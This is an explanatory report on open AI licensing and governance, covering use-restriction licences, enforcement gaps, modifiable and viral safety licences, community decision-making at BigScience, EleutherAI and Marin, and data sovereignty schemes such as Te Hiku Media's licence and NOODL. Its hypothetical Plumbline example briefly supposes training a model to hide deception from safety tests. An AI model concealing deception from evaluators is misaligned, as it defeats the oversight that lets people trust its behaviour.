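| Permissive licence | 61.4% |
| Custom licence that includes use restrictions, such as Llama's or a RAIL licence | 17.8% |
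| Google's Gemma terms, with a separate use policy | 3.4% |

Developers have both removed and reinstated use restrictions. DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. Stable Diffusion's developers dropped their use restrictions and later brought them back. AI2 removed the restrictions from its Dolma dataset, which allowed it to release the OLMo models trained on Dolma under Apache 2.0.

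### Do developers pass the bans on?

Like copyleft terms, the bans often get lost when developers reuse a model. Jewitt and colleagues searched GitHub for Python programs that ran any of 9,112 popular Hugging Face models, and found such programs in about 136,000 repositories. In 35.5% of the links from a model to a program, the programmer had replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. Licences with use restrictions survived in only 0.4% of cases.

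Jewitt and colleagues searched each repository's licence and notice files, so the 0.4% figure shows that programmers hardly ever repeat a model's bans where a user would look for them. It does not show that nearly all of them broke the licence. A program that names a model and fetches it from Hugging Face when it runs contains no weights, so its author may not be distributing the model. Programmers may also put their own code under any licence, as long as they pass on the model's terms with the model. Jewitt and colleagues also calculated that a different choice of licence would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts they found in applications, which suggests carelessness more than terms that are impossible to meet.

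*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared 320,065 pairs of parent models and their modified versions on Hugging Face. The licence changed in about 15% of pairs, usually from restrictive terms to permissive or copyleft ones. Google's Gemma terms most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, even though they require developers to pass the agreement on. The paper suggests that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action.

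### Who can detect a violation?

McDuff and colleagues concluded in 2025 that tools for tracking whether people obey these licences were "severely lacking". Open-source projects usually find violations by scanning code automatically, reviewing it by hand or relying on reports from the community. A scanner can find a restricted component in a program, but it can't detect what people do with the program. For example, someone writing a spam filter and someone writing spam may call the same model in the same way.

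The 2025 study suggests public channels for complaints, along with fingerprints that identify a model and watermarks in its output. The fingerprints and watermarks would help to show which model produced a text, but someone would still have to establish that the use was forbidden. The study also predicts that some developers will give up on tracing and try to disable dangerous abilities in the model instead.

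Suppose the Plumbline volunteers release their grading model under a RAIL-style licence that forbids using it to train a model to hide deception from safety tests. Such training would be among the most harmful uses of a grading model. A company could do it entirely on its own servers, so the volunteers would probably find out only if an employee told them.

### Who may sue?

Even when a violation is known, it may be unclear who can sue. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell imagines that BigScience releases a model, a firm called OtherCorp improves it, and somebody uses OtherCorp's version to harass a person online. Mitchell could not tell from the licence's text whether the victim or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether BigScience could sue OtherCorp if OtherCorp did nothing.

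The difficulty is that OtherCorp has to include the bans in its contracts as "an enforceable provision", but BigScience did not specify who may enforce them or whether anyone must. By default, the parties to a contract can enforce it, and here those are OtherCorp and its user. The copyright owner can also sue for infringement, and that might be BigScience, OtherCorp or both, depending on who did what. The victim is neither a party to the contract nor a copyright owner, so cannot use either route.

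Outsiders can sometimes enforce a contract made for their benefit. When Mitchell wrote, the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit, was suing the television maker Vizio on this theory. It argued that buying Vizio's televisions entitled it to the source code that the GPL promises. A harassment victim would have a harder case because they would have received nothing under the licence.

Mitchell says a stronger licence could oblige firms like OtherCorp to enforce the bans, let the original contributors enforce them too, require developers to report suspected violations, and give victims an explicit right to sue. These changes would make the threat of legal action more credible without adding new bans. They would also make the licence riskier for companies, since OtherCorp would have to police its own customers.

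BigScience's licence names "the participants of BigScience" as the licensor, which suggests that the contributors share the power to enforce it. But it doesn't say how they would decide whether to sue. The RAIL Initiative lets whoever adopts the licence decide whether to enforce it, and argues that the restrictions deter misuse even when nobody enforces them. In practice, the original publisher controls enforcement, if it can afford a lawyer. McDuff and colleagues noted in 2025 that no court had yet tested such clauses.

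Hosting platforms can remove models without going to court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, and its staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence. Hugging Face at first redacted its record of the request, and did not say that the rightsholder had made it until after the press reported on the case. Removal is quick and cheap compared with a lawsuit, but a platform can delete only the copies it hosts, and contributors have no vote on its decisions.

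Developers who publish a use policy separately from the licence are in an even weaker position. According to the 2026 model-card study, US courts are often unwilling to enforce terms that are available only through a link and that the user never clearly accepted. A policy can also contradict a permissive licence. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500 in the study, nearly all under Apache 2.0. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards (the models' description pages) do not mention it. The study proposes attaching the use policy to a revised Apache licence and having users acknowledge safety information before they download a model.

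### Licences that contributors can change or withdraw

A RAIL licence fixes its list of bans on the day of release, before anyone knows how people will use the model. In April 2024 Microsoft published WizardLM 2 under Apache 2.0 and soon deleted it because nobody had tested it for toxic output. People had already downloaded and reshared it, and Microsoft could not revoke the licence. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to argue for licences that can be changed after release.

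Their "modifiable" licences give the contributor three rights: to make users move to a newer version, to add use restrictions, and to end the licence altogether. Gagnon and colleagues illustrate them with a model that analyses how workers move, so that employers can prevent accidents:

1. The contributor releases the model under an ordinary licence with an M in front of its name, such as M-MIT, to warn users that the terms may change.
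2. The contributor learns that people are using the model for mass surveillance, by recognising individuals from their walk.
3. The contributor bans gait analysis for surveillance. If the model also turns out to treat women unfairly, the contributor can ban gait analysis altogether and offer software that corrects the bias. If the possible abuses are too many, the contributor can withdraw the licence.
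4. Users get 30 days to comply. A harder change would justify a longer period.
5. Anyone who has passed the model on must add the notice to their own copy and inform their users in the same way.

The contributor must act in good faith to fix a defect, prevent harm to society or avoid legal liability. A change must apply to everyone in a similar position, and a ban must be clear enough to follow, so a ban on "evil purposes" would be too vague. The contributor may not demand royalties, create new duties about redistribution or cut off a competitor. These limits make the power safer for users, but they also prevent contributors from using it against a company that closes their work. The Plumbline group, for instance, could not use it to switch its users from permissive terms to copyleft.

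Users would lose the assurance that their rights last. Gagnon and colleagues accept that some will avoid modifiable software because they might have to remove it later. They reply that many firms already design their products to work with several language models, partly to avoid depending on one supplier. This design makes it easier to swap a chatbot's model, but some users need one particular version. For example, a laboratory that tracks from year to year how often models deceive people has to score them all with the same grading model. If the contributor forces an update, the new scores are no longer comparable with the old ones. Gagnon and colleagues also point out that a replacement model needs new performance and safety tests, which may take longer than 30 days.

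The people most likely to comply are also not the ones who most worry the contributor. Git, which most code-sharing sites use, has no "kill switch", and copies do not report back to the original. Notices passed from project to project can stop at an abandoned one. Gagnon and colleagues suggest a mailing list for licence changes or automatic alerts from the hosting platforms, but a surveillance firm could ignore an alert that would lead a careful hospital to remove the model.

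BigScience's licence for BLOOM grants permission irrevocably, but it also reserves a right to restrict forbidden uses remotely and requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. BigCode dropped the duty to update in its own licence and explained that its models contain no mechanism for remote restriction. Only someone who hosts a model online can cut off a user, by cancelling the user's access key.

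A modifiable licence gives control to whoever granted it. In a company's project, Gagnon and colleagues want the company to hold that control, not the employee who uploaded the code, though they suggest giving outside community members a part in the decision. Since Plumbline has no CLA, the draft wording could allow any contributor to withdraw their own contribution, so one unhappy volunteer could disrupt the tool for everyone.

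The Free Software Foundation holds that a program is not free if its developer can revoke the licence or add restrictions when the user has done nothing wrong. The Open Source Definition does not mention revocation, but it would rule out a new licence term banning use for surveillance.

### Licences that require safety work

All of these terms restrict what users may do, but a licence can also require them to act. In a small example described in *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), anyone who shares a modified BigCode model must provide a model card at least as good as the original. This goes against normal practice on Hugging Face. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and roughly 30% of derived models have cards with wording that indicates automatic generation.

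In *A Viral License for AI Safety*, Vendrov and Kozak propose a licence that would spread safety duties the way the GPL spreads its own terms. Because most AI research builds on existing code and models, they argue, such a licence would make the first developers of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) more likely to follow those duties. They list possible clauses but do not draft a full licence.

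| Clause | What a user would have to do |
|---|---|
| Virality | Publish whatever they build on the code or model under the same licence or a stricter one |
| Windfall | After reaching a set level of success, give some earnings to the wider world or to AI safety organisations |
| Join the winner | Stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI, and help it instead |
| Audit | Accept outside inspection or some other form of transparency |
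| Responsible non-disclosure | Check a model before release, for example by showing it to an outside safety researcher or giving the community a week's notice |
| Best practices | Follow a fixed list of measures, such as having testers try to make the model misbehave |
| Broad principles | Commit to aims such as privacy, human rights and avoiding discrimination |
| Later versions | Possibly obey future versions of the licence as well |

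Vendrov and Kozak acknowledge that the audit clause would be hard to apply without an organisation to carry out the audits, and they suggest a company, a university group or a regulator. They also reject full public transparency because it could help malicious users.

A fixed list of best practices soon goes out of date, because researchers have yet to invent many important safety measures. The clause on later versions is meant to solve this. The GPL lets developers choose whether future versions apply to their code, but Vendrov and Kozak consider making later versions compulsory. They concede that this would probably reduce adoption, perhaps enough to make the licence impractical.

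Under the proposal, a committee of respected people from AI safety and policy would judge violations, and might run an automated test instead of deciding each case by hand. Courts would be the last resort. For a drastic violation, the licence might require every participant to stop publishing work that builds on the licensed code. This would pressure the violator by withholding future research, but it would also punish everyone who had complied.

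### Would companies accept safety duties?

One reader commenting on the proposal objected that the GPL's history counts against it, because large companies take great care to avoid GPL software and will write their own closed version if they need one. The reader found it hard to imagine code so good that Google would accept such a licence to get it, especially as few others have as much data or engineering talent as Google.

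Vendrov replied that companies fear the GPL because it can destroy their ability to sell closed software and can strengthen their competitors, while most of the safety clauses would add only a small overhead to using or releasing the code. Another commenter argued more strongly that companies could keep all their profits under a safety licence as long as they followed its rules, and that no large technology company wants to cause human extinction. The first reader largely accepted this.

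The reply works for only some of the clauses. An audit or a week's notice before release would burden a company far less than publishing its source code. But the windfall clause would require a company to give up some of its profits, and "join the winner" could require it to abandon its main product. The virality clause is ambiguous. Its wording suggests that a company must publish what it builds, which is the same drawback as the GPL's, but it may mean only that the safety duties carry over to derivative works, in which case the company could keep its software closed. Vendrov himself singled out the later-versions clause as comparably dangerous for companies, because it might give a third party too much control over their future.

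A narrower licence that required an audit and a short list of tests, but no payments or automatic updates, would therefore be more likely to succeed. But the chardet rewrite strengthens the objection that companies could rebuild the code to avoid the licence. Weights and rare datasets are harder to replace than code, so a safety licence would have more force if it covered them. However, the companies that train the most capable models are also best able to make their own replacements, so the duties might fall mainly on smaller firms.

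Vague wording could also make the licence ineffective. Another commenter saw promise in the idea but doubted that anyone could turn the broad principles into rules clear enough for a company's lawyer to apply. A lawyer can check whether the company has hired an auditor or given a week's notice, but can hardly check whether it has upheld "user agency", one of the listed principles.

### Pooling enforcement in one body

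A volunteer project can rarely afford to sue a large company. In 2023 three researchers proposed Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement (CAITE), in which many projects would share one enforcer. Two of them, Cason Schmit and Jennifer Wagner, explain the proposal in the Undark article *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights*.

Schmit and Wagner propose that developers release models and datasets free of charge under licences whose ethical duties carry over to work built on them. Users might have to assess and disclose the risks of their applications, label deepfakes or report any bias they discover. Each developer would also pass enforcement powers to a single "quasi-governmental" body. Schmit and Wagner compare this body to patent trolls, firms that buy up patents to profit from suing people, but call it a "troll for good" that would answer to the community of AI developers.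 It could fine offenders, issue guidance, recall harmful models and reward whistleblowers.

| Design | Who holds control | Who could change the terms after release |
|---|---|---|
| RAIL, as in BLOOM's licence | The original publisher | Nobody, for copies already released |
| Modifiable licence | The contributor who granted it, or that person's employer | The same contributor, for all users at once |
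| Viral safety licence | An outside committee, with the courts as a last resort | Whoever writes later versions, if these are compulsory |
| CAITE | An outside enforcer with powers from many developers | Developers and people whom AI affects, by a process yet to be settled |

CAITE avoids Mitchell's problem because everyone would know who may act. A body that handles many cases could also hire investigators and build up experience, and its rewards for whistleblowers address violations hidden on a company's own servers. But its powers would come from contracts and copyright, not legislation. Its fines would be payments that users had agreed to in advance, and courts in some countries refuse to enforce such payments when they far exceed the actual loss. A recall, like a withdrawn licence, could not reach every copy.

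Schmit and Wagner expect the scheme to gain strength as it grows, since companies outside it would miss out on more and more shared work. The early stages would be difficult because 61.4% of the most popular models were under permissive licences in January 2026, so a company that disliked CAITE's terms could easily find a model without them.

Schmit and Wagner leave open who would run the body and where it would be based. How much control contributors keep depends mostly on those two choices. If the Plumbline group joined, it would gain an enforcer that a large company might take seriously. It could also lose the freedom to forgive a violation or make its own deals, such as letting a company off in return for its test results. If AI companies paid for the body or filled its board, the group would have given its rights to the firms it wanted to restrain.

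## Who makes the decisions in community-run AI projects?

The participants of BigScience jointly license BLOOM to its users, but one executive at the company Hugging Face had the final say over the project. In other well-known community projects, a small group also makes the decisions, usually the people who control the computing power or have to keep the software working for its users.

### What developers of 14 projects reported

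Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. They asked how people join the work, why they do it and who makes the decisions. The researchers started with a list of 250 heavily downloaded models on Hugging Face. It lacked community-driven projects, so they added some they already knew. The sample therefore can't show how common each kind of project is, though the gap in the list suggests that volunteers rarely produce the most popular models.

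The researchers sorted the projects into five types:

| Type | Examples | Who decides before release |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Meta's Llama, Hugging Face's SmolLM | The company's staff, who may consider outside requests |
| One research institute | AI2's OLMo, AI Singapore's SEA-LION | The institute, with some influence from donors and partners |
| Several organisations | OpenGPT-X, run by ten German organisations | The partners, each with a role under the grant agreement |
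| Volunteers with a non-profit sponsor | EleutherAI's Pythia, SpeakLeash's Bielik | A core group of the non-profit's staff and close associates |
| Volunteers with a company sponsor | BigScience's BLOOM | Working groups, though the company has a large influence and sometimes the final say |

Aya, a multilingual project, could go in either of the last two rows. Its sponsor was the non-profit arm of the company Cohere, and Linåker and colleagues classify it both ways.

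Across these types, many more people take part after a model's release than before it. Training needs expensive chips and rare skills, and a developer at AI2 said partners have to agree on a collaboration before the experiments begin. After release, anyone with modest resources can adapt or test the model. The Indonesian company GoTo, for example, used SEA-LION to build a customer-service assistant that works in Javanese and Sundanese. But people who join at this stage have only access rights, because the core team has already chosen the data, the design and the licence.

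One weakness of the study is that Linåker and colleagues interviewed people who develop the models, usually one per project, and not volunteers whose ideas a core team had rejected. They acknowledge that interviewees may have made their projects sound better than they are. Safety also hardly came up in the interviews, which they call "striking", so we learn little from the study about who decides whether a model is safe to release.

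### How Hugging Face kept the final say at BigScience

BigScience ran from May 2021 to July 2022 and, according to *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (2023), brought together over 1,000 volunteer researchers. The organisers sent 200 to 300 personal invitations and then opened the project to everyone. They had already chosen the main goal, a multilingual language model that other researchers could study. According to the project's own case study, *BigScience* (2022), the organisers set up the first working groups to match the early participants' interests and invited people to start more. The project eventually had 30 groups, according to *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model.

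One of these groups studied which of two basic designs the model should have, and others found and prepared the training data. Participants wrote an ethical charter together, and members with legal and philosophical training guided the terms for releasing the project's work. Volunteers therefore had an unusually large role in shaping the licence.

Hugging Face controlled the BLOOM project's access to computing power. The model was trained on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and only Hugging Face dealt with its administrators. The company also had between 12 and 45 people working on the project full time, so it could put far more hours into each decision than a volunteer could. Its chief scientific officer had final authority.

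### How wide use centralises control at EleutherAI

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord. It had no formal membership when its participants described it in *EleutherAI* (2022). Anyone could join the server, and almost every channel was open. Participants started projects that interested them, then looked for volunteers and computing power.

This way of working depended on people's spare time. The NonProfit Times quotes the group's leaders as saying that research on top of a forty-hour job was "unsustainable for most contributors". In 2023 they set up a non-profit, run by Stella Biderman and two colleagues, with enough donations and grants for more than 20 contributors to work full time.

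Volunteers at EleutherAI still organise their own projects, and they sometimes lead an official one when the staff are too busy. But the core team now has the last word on GPT-NeoX, a library for training models, and the LM Evaluation Harness, a library for testing them. EleutherAI's interviewee told Linåker and colleagues that the team values suggestions but that "we are the decision makers", because dozens of users rely on the training library in production and thousands rely on the evaluation library. A careless change could break their systems.

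Suppose Plumbline, the imaginary testing tool, becomes equally popular. Its contributors vote to reword several hundred test questions they find confusing. Laboratories that track models over time can no longer compare new scores with earlier ones. The same update changes the format of the results file, which breaks a company's automatic release checks. Neither the laboratories nor the company had a vote. To protect such users, the group would probably appoint a few experienced maintainers who could reject or delay changes, even popular ones.

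Wide adoption can therefore take power away from most contributors without any company taking over. Maintainers can reduce this effect by publishing a new version and continuing to support the old one, but that takes extra work. Unhappy contributors can also fork the tool. But a common test is useful because everyone uses the same one, so a fork becomes less useful as the original grows more popular.

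Outsiders can still influence EleutherAI's libraries by offering finished code. The company SynthLabs wrote a feature for training models on human feedback and asked to add it to GPT-NeoX, and EleutherAI's team helped. Intel and AMD have contributed code that makes the library run better on their chips. Unpaid volunteers find this harder. Two of them added support for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. The interviewee said such contributions are rare because they take scarce skills and a huge amount of work.

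EleutherAI now lists 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. Its *Building the Global Research Community* reports that the organization has more than 200 active members a month and has distributed over $1 million to community projects. This money helps volunteers pursue their own ideas, but whoever allocates it has some power over which ideas go ahead.

Donors worry about who will control EleutherAI in future. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), large foundations ask Biderman how they can know EleutherAI won't "pull an OpenAI", a reference to OpenAI's move from non-profit research to commercial business.

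### SpeakLeash, Aya and the options for dissenters

The SpeakLeash Foundation makes Bielik, a family of Polish language models. Its founders make the critical decisions about training. An interviewee from the foundation said that few people in Poland have the necessary expertise and that involving 300 people in training would be inefficient. The wider community has about 100 active members on Discord and another 3,500 or so who mostly read. Community members have built tools for collecting data and checking its quality, and a survey on toxic language has received over 60,000 responses.

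Aya had more than 3,000 contributors and aimed to cover 101 languages. Cohere for AI, Cohere's non-profit arm, started the project and set its structure and deadlines. Contributors chose how much to do and whether to take a leading role. An interviewee described the project as built "by the community for the community", but Cohere for AI picked the underlying model, Google's mT5.

Whoever controls the training and the accounts usually chooses the licence and release date. In these two projects, that means the founders and Cohere for AI. But the terms of the underlying model may limit their choice of licence. SpeakLeash, for example, built on a model from the French company Mistral.

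| Project | Who pays | What a contributor who disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|
| BigScience | The French government, through subsidised computing, and Hugging Face, through staff time | Argue in a working group, start a new one or leave |
| EleutherAI | Donors and grant-makers | Start a separate project on Discord or fork a library |
| SpeakLeash | The Polish supercomputing centre Cyfronet, which provides computing power for training | Work on a community project or adapt a released model |
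| Aya | Cohere, through its non-profit arm | Do less, leave or adapt a released model, as the volunteers behind Maya did |

Contributors who object during training have the least leverage, because there is no finished model to copy and the core team controls the chips. A threat to leave is more effective in data work, where a project may depend on a few speakers of a particular language.

### Are committees worth the cost?

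The interviewee from EleutherAI thought BigScience had been a poor way to run a research project. "Committees are very inefficient ways to reach consensus", the interviewee said, because a group directing dozens of people ends up looking for compromise rather than agreement. This is one person's impression, from a different project, and nobody has measured how much time BigScience lost. But the complaint is plausible, especially since Hugging Face could overrule the groups, so volunteers went through long discussions without having the final say.

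The argument for committees is that they provide things a small technical team would not. BigScience's members included linguists, lawyers, philosophers and anthropologists as well as computer scientists. A few engineers could have trained a model faster, but they would have been less likely to produce the charter or the licence. BigScience's interviewee also said that many volunteers joined to share skills and learn from each other, which they would have had little chance to do in a project that used them only for their labour. Working through committees, the project trained and released a model with 176 billion parameters in little more than a year.

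Committees seem better suited to some decisions than others. If people disagree about which languages to include or which uses to forbid, a compromise may be the best available result, and those affected are more likely to accept it if they took part. But when a training run fails overnight, somebody has to decide quickly what to do, and a compromise between two technical fixes may be worse than either. EleutherAI's interviewee similarly described different governance structures as tools for different needs.

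### Where BigScience's people took its work

Linåker and colleagues report that after the BigScience workshop ended, contributors took its code, infrastructure and techniques to other organisations, including the AI companies Mistral and Cohere. BigScience's interviewee said that lessons from the project had also shaped Hugging Face's model-sharing site, its library for handling datasets and its software for running models.

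The study does not trace particular pieces of code, so it is hard to tell how much these companies drew on BigScience. Still, they could learn from the project without using BLOOM, and they could reuse the project's code without accepting BLOOM's use restrictions, which cover only the model. The volunteers influenced commercial AI but had no say over how the companies used their methods.

EleutherAI's work spread in a similar way. When Meta released its first Llama model, EleutherAI volunteers and Hugging Face staff wrote the code for running it in Hugging Face's software. They drew heavily on EleutherAI's own model code because the two models had such similar designs.

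### Marin opens the training process

David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford University in 2024 to open up the stage of development that most projects keep closed. Under Marin's guidelines, every experiment begins as a public post on GitHub that states a goal or predicts the result. Someone then submits the code, a small trial run and an estimate of the full cost. Reviewers check these and decide whether the full experiment goes ahead. The results go in the same post.

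Marin invites anyone who shares its aims to contribute, but according to its contribution rules, the maintainers are unlikely to accept spelling corrections or speculative rewrites. They also refuse code that an AI agent produced in one attempt, because their own agents could do the same and checking it takes longer than submitting it. As AI makes code easier to write, the people who review it will likely hold more of the power in such projects.

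Marin's early runs relied on very few people. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes a run that one person kept going on most days. Hall writes in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) that the project had reached the limit of what one full-time worker could do with borrowed computers. It therefore joined Open Athena, a non-profit that brings advanced AI to universities, and grew to ten full-time staff in about a year. Open Athena now employs all of Marin's full-time engineers.

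Donors supply Marin's computing power. Google provided it for the earlier models. The foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife Lori provided it for the largest, which has 535 billion parameters, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The first stage of that model's training finished on 5 November 2026.

*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) explains how chip supply shaped the technical choices. Marin received 768 processors on 15 July and wanted the best possible model by December. This left about 25 days to prepare, 80 to train and 15 in reserve. Each week the team asked whether to keep improving the model's efficiency or start training. It also kept the design close to two earlier models that had trained smoothly, because a failed run would have been such a serious setback. A two-week public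 consultation would have taken more than half of the preparation time.

Open Athena's staff made the main decisions, though outsiders could follow the training live and read the reasons for them. Hall names the people responsible, including Larry Dial for the model's design and Will Held for the final mix of training data, so a contributor who disagrees knows whom to persuade. If that fails, the contributor can take the published code and run the experiment elsewhere, though probably on a much smaller scale. A company can also take the code and run its own experiments. Kilaru and Hall (2025) announced the project's first models, data and code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*.

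Marin has not yet caught up with the best open-weight models. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) estimates that Snowball, a smaller Marin model, is nine to fifteen months behind the leading models of similar size. Feuer notes that other new laboratories buy private datasets and hire large engineering teams, whereas Marin depends on a non-profit's funding and works in public.

Philanthropy may not be enough to close the gap. The April 2026 Interconnects essay *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* argues that only a consortium of companies can provide stable, long-term funding for open models near the frontier. It also points to high-profile departures at AI2 and Alibaba's Qwen, which suggest that even well-funded laboratories depend on a few people. A consortium would prevent any one company from controlling the models, but its members would still be companies, so volunteers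 would have a say only if the founding agreement gave them one.

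## How can people who give data or computing power keep a say?

People who give data to an AI project usually lose control of it during training. Suppose a crisis helpline gives Plumbline, the imaginary testing tool, several thousand anonymised conversations so that its grading model can learn to spot a chatbot manipulating a distressed person. A year after the group publishes the weights, callers object and the helpline asks for its data back. The group can delete its files, but the conversations and the rest of the training data have together changed a huge number of weights, and nobody can reliably remove the conversations' effect. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice of training data as a one-time decision that developers have little ability to undo. The group could retrain without the conversations, but everyone who had downloaded the old weights would still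 have them.

People who lend computing power have even less to take back. Once the project publishes its weights, they get the same access rights as everyone else. Contributors who want a lasting say therefore have to arrange it before training starts, either in a contract or in the model's design.

### Te Hiku Media and the guardianship of Māori speech

Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive. Using public funding and working with a local technology company, it set out to build software that could transcribe te reo Māori, the Māori language.

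The software needed recordings of known phrases. Te Hiku first explained the project to elders and asked them to read aloud at the station, then opened the work to everyone. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days to read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of speech. The contributors gave their recordings under Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga licence, which commits Te Hiku to using the data only to benefit Māori people.

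The terms of guardianship, or kaitiakitanga, differ between Te Hiku Media's products. For its pronunciation app, Rongo, Te Hiku Media names itself as guardian, or kaitiaki, of everything users share, and promises to use it only in ways that fit Māori custom and help revive the language. For its transcription tool, Kaituhi, it leaves guardianship of a recording with whoever uploaded it. It also forbids anyone to use Kaituhi to build Māori datasets or language models. For instance, a company may not run its own Māori audio through the tool and train a rival model on the transcripts.

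Technology companies tried to buy the rights to the speech data and the software, but Te Hiku refused. In Gazibara's *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*, Te Hiku's Peter-Lucas Jones recalls that earlier generations were beaten for speaking Māori and says that companies now want to "sell our language back to us as a service". According to the licence, the community would let itself be "colonised digitally" if it simply open-sourced its data.

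Despite its refusal, Te Hiku has made speech recognition available to Māori speakers, releasing its recogniser under the Kaitiakitanga licence. The recogniser is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). A researcher named Keegan has been stricter, according to the same article, and has not released the synthetic Māori voice that Keegan built. Keegan wants guardianship of the voice to pass to the three iwi (tribes) of Katipa, the speaker behind it, and is discussing this with them.

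The licence binds only people who get data or software from Te Hiku. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser, Whisper, on web audio that included Māori. Te Hiku published a critique of Whisper, listed on its page *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, but its licence gave it no power over recordings that OpenAI had found elsewhere. Te Hiku's strongest protection is that it holds the recordings and can refuse to share them. If a copy leaked, Te Hiku would have to find the user and persuade a court, as with any other licence.

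The people who read the phrases also depend on Te Hiku's judgement. Te Hiku calls the licence a work in progress and reserves the right to change it, which makes the terms harder for a company to plan around. Contributors know the organisation they have entrusted with their voices, but they cannot fully predict its future decisions. Others have built on the idea, including Taiuru, who has proposed five more Māori data licences based on Te Hiku's.

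### African licences with different terms for richer users

Te Hiku can weigh each request separately, but the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) sorts users in advance by location. The lawyers Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino led its design in consultation with African language communities. Tarkowski (2026) explains the reasoning in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*. An ordinary open licence gives a researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company the same rights, but the company has the chips, money and staff to turn a dataset into a product quickly. Its product may reach African users before local developers finish theirs.

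The South African laboratory Lelapa AI adapted the idea in its Esethu licence. *The Esethu Framework* (2025) describes how licensing income pays for more data collection.

| | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the easier terms | Users in any country that the World Bank does not class as high-income | Users in Africa |
| What other users provide | A benefit chosen by the dataset's provider, before they use the data | Licence income, which goes into extending the dataset |
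| First dataset | Speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers | Speech in isiXhosa, a South African language |

Under NOODL, the benefit doesn't have to be money. A university in Germany, for example, might offer computing time, train local researchers or include them in building a system. Companies may use the data commercially, and those in developing countries owe no benefit. All users must give credit and share adapted data on the same terms. The law is unsettled on whether this sharing requirement covers a model trained on the data, as it is for copyleft.

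The World Bank does not class China as a high-income country, so NOODL would let a large Chinese AI company use the Dholuo recordings on the same terms as a Kenyan start-up, while a small laboratory in Portugal would owe something in return. Tarkowski considers this a weakness. Lelapa AI's narrower dividing line avoids this problem but excludes poor countries outside Africa. A line based on location also gives multinationals a reason to request data through a local office.

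The people who made the Dholuo dataset took part in workshops on how to share it and chose the NOODL licence themselves. This gave them more of a say than most data contributors get. The process also took work that a standard licence would not have required, and someone still has to negotiate the benefits and watch for misuse. Tarkowski notes that it is unclear what a community could do if a company broke the terms. As of April 2026, NOODL covered only the Dholuo dataset.

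Many African projects cannot choose a licence like NOODL, which treats users differently by country. Creative Commons, the non-profit whose licences NOODL builds on, acknowledges that funders often require fully open terms and that its own licences cannot prevent extractive reuse. Some advocates of openness objected to NOODL because they said it encloses a shared resource. They have a point, because such a licence would fail the Open Source Definition's ban on discriminating against groups. But a community that could only release its data unconditionally or keep it secret might reasonably keep it secret, and then nobody else could use it.

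Hosting sites can make such terms easier to apply. In *What should open source AI aspire to be?*, a talk given with Kasia Odrozek, Baack describes the Mozilla Data Collective, which hosts the Dholuo dataset and lets data providers decide who may use their data and for what purpose. A provider can refuse to let a company download the recordings, but has to rely on the licence after a download.

### BigCode's opt-out for programmers

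BigCode, the project behind several code-writing models, collected people's work before giving them a chance to object. In 2022 it published The Stack, a large dataset of permissively licensed code from GitHub. Programmers can enter their username in a tool called "Am I in The Stack?" to see which of their repositories BigCode copied and ask it to remove them. BigCode then leaves the code out of the next version. People who download The Stack must agree to switch to newer versions, so that removals also apply to copies in use.

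BigCode trained its StarCoder models on version 1.2 of The Stack dataset, which excluded code whose developers had opted out by February 2023. Programmers who objected later could keep their code out of later datasets, but this didn't change StarCoder's weights or the copies others had already downloaded.

The opt-out also does little to restrain companies. To use it, a programmer has to know that the dataset exists, and copies of the code may remain in other people's repositories. Companies can still collect the code directly from GitHub, since the permissive licence allows it. BigCode's models lose almost no performance when a few people opt out, so the project can easily keep offering the option, but each programmer has little leverage.

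### How FlexOlmo keeps each owner's data in a separate module

FlexOlmo, a language model from AI2 (the Allen Institute for AI), keeps what it learned from each private dataset in separate weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Developers normally train the modules of such a model together on all the data, but Shi and colleagues trained them apart:

1. AI2 trains a model with 7 billion parameters on public web text and gives every data owner a copy.
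2. Each owner duplicates the model's feed-forward layers, which process tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time. The owner freezes the original layers and trains the duplicates on private data, which never leaves the owner's computers.
3. The owner also trains a routing vector, a list of numbers that represents the kind of text the module handles. It starts as the average of numerical summaries of sample documents.
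4. AI2 puts all the modules into one model and stacks their routing vectors into a router. For a token with vector *x*, the router scores module *i* by the product *rᵢ·x*, where *rᵢ* is the module's routing vector. The four modules with the highest scores process the token, and the model adds up their outputs, giving more weight to higher scores.
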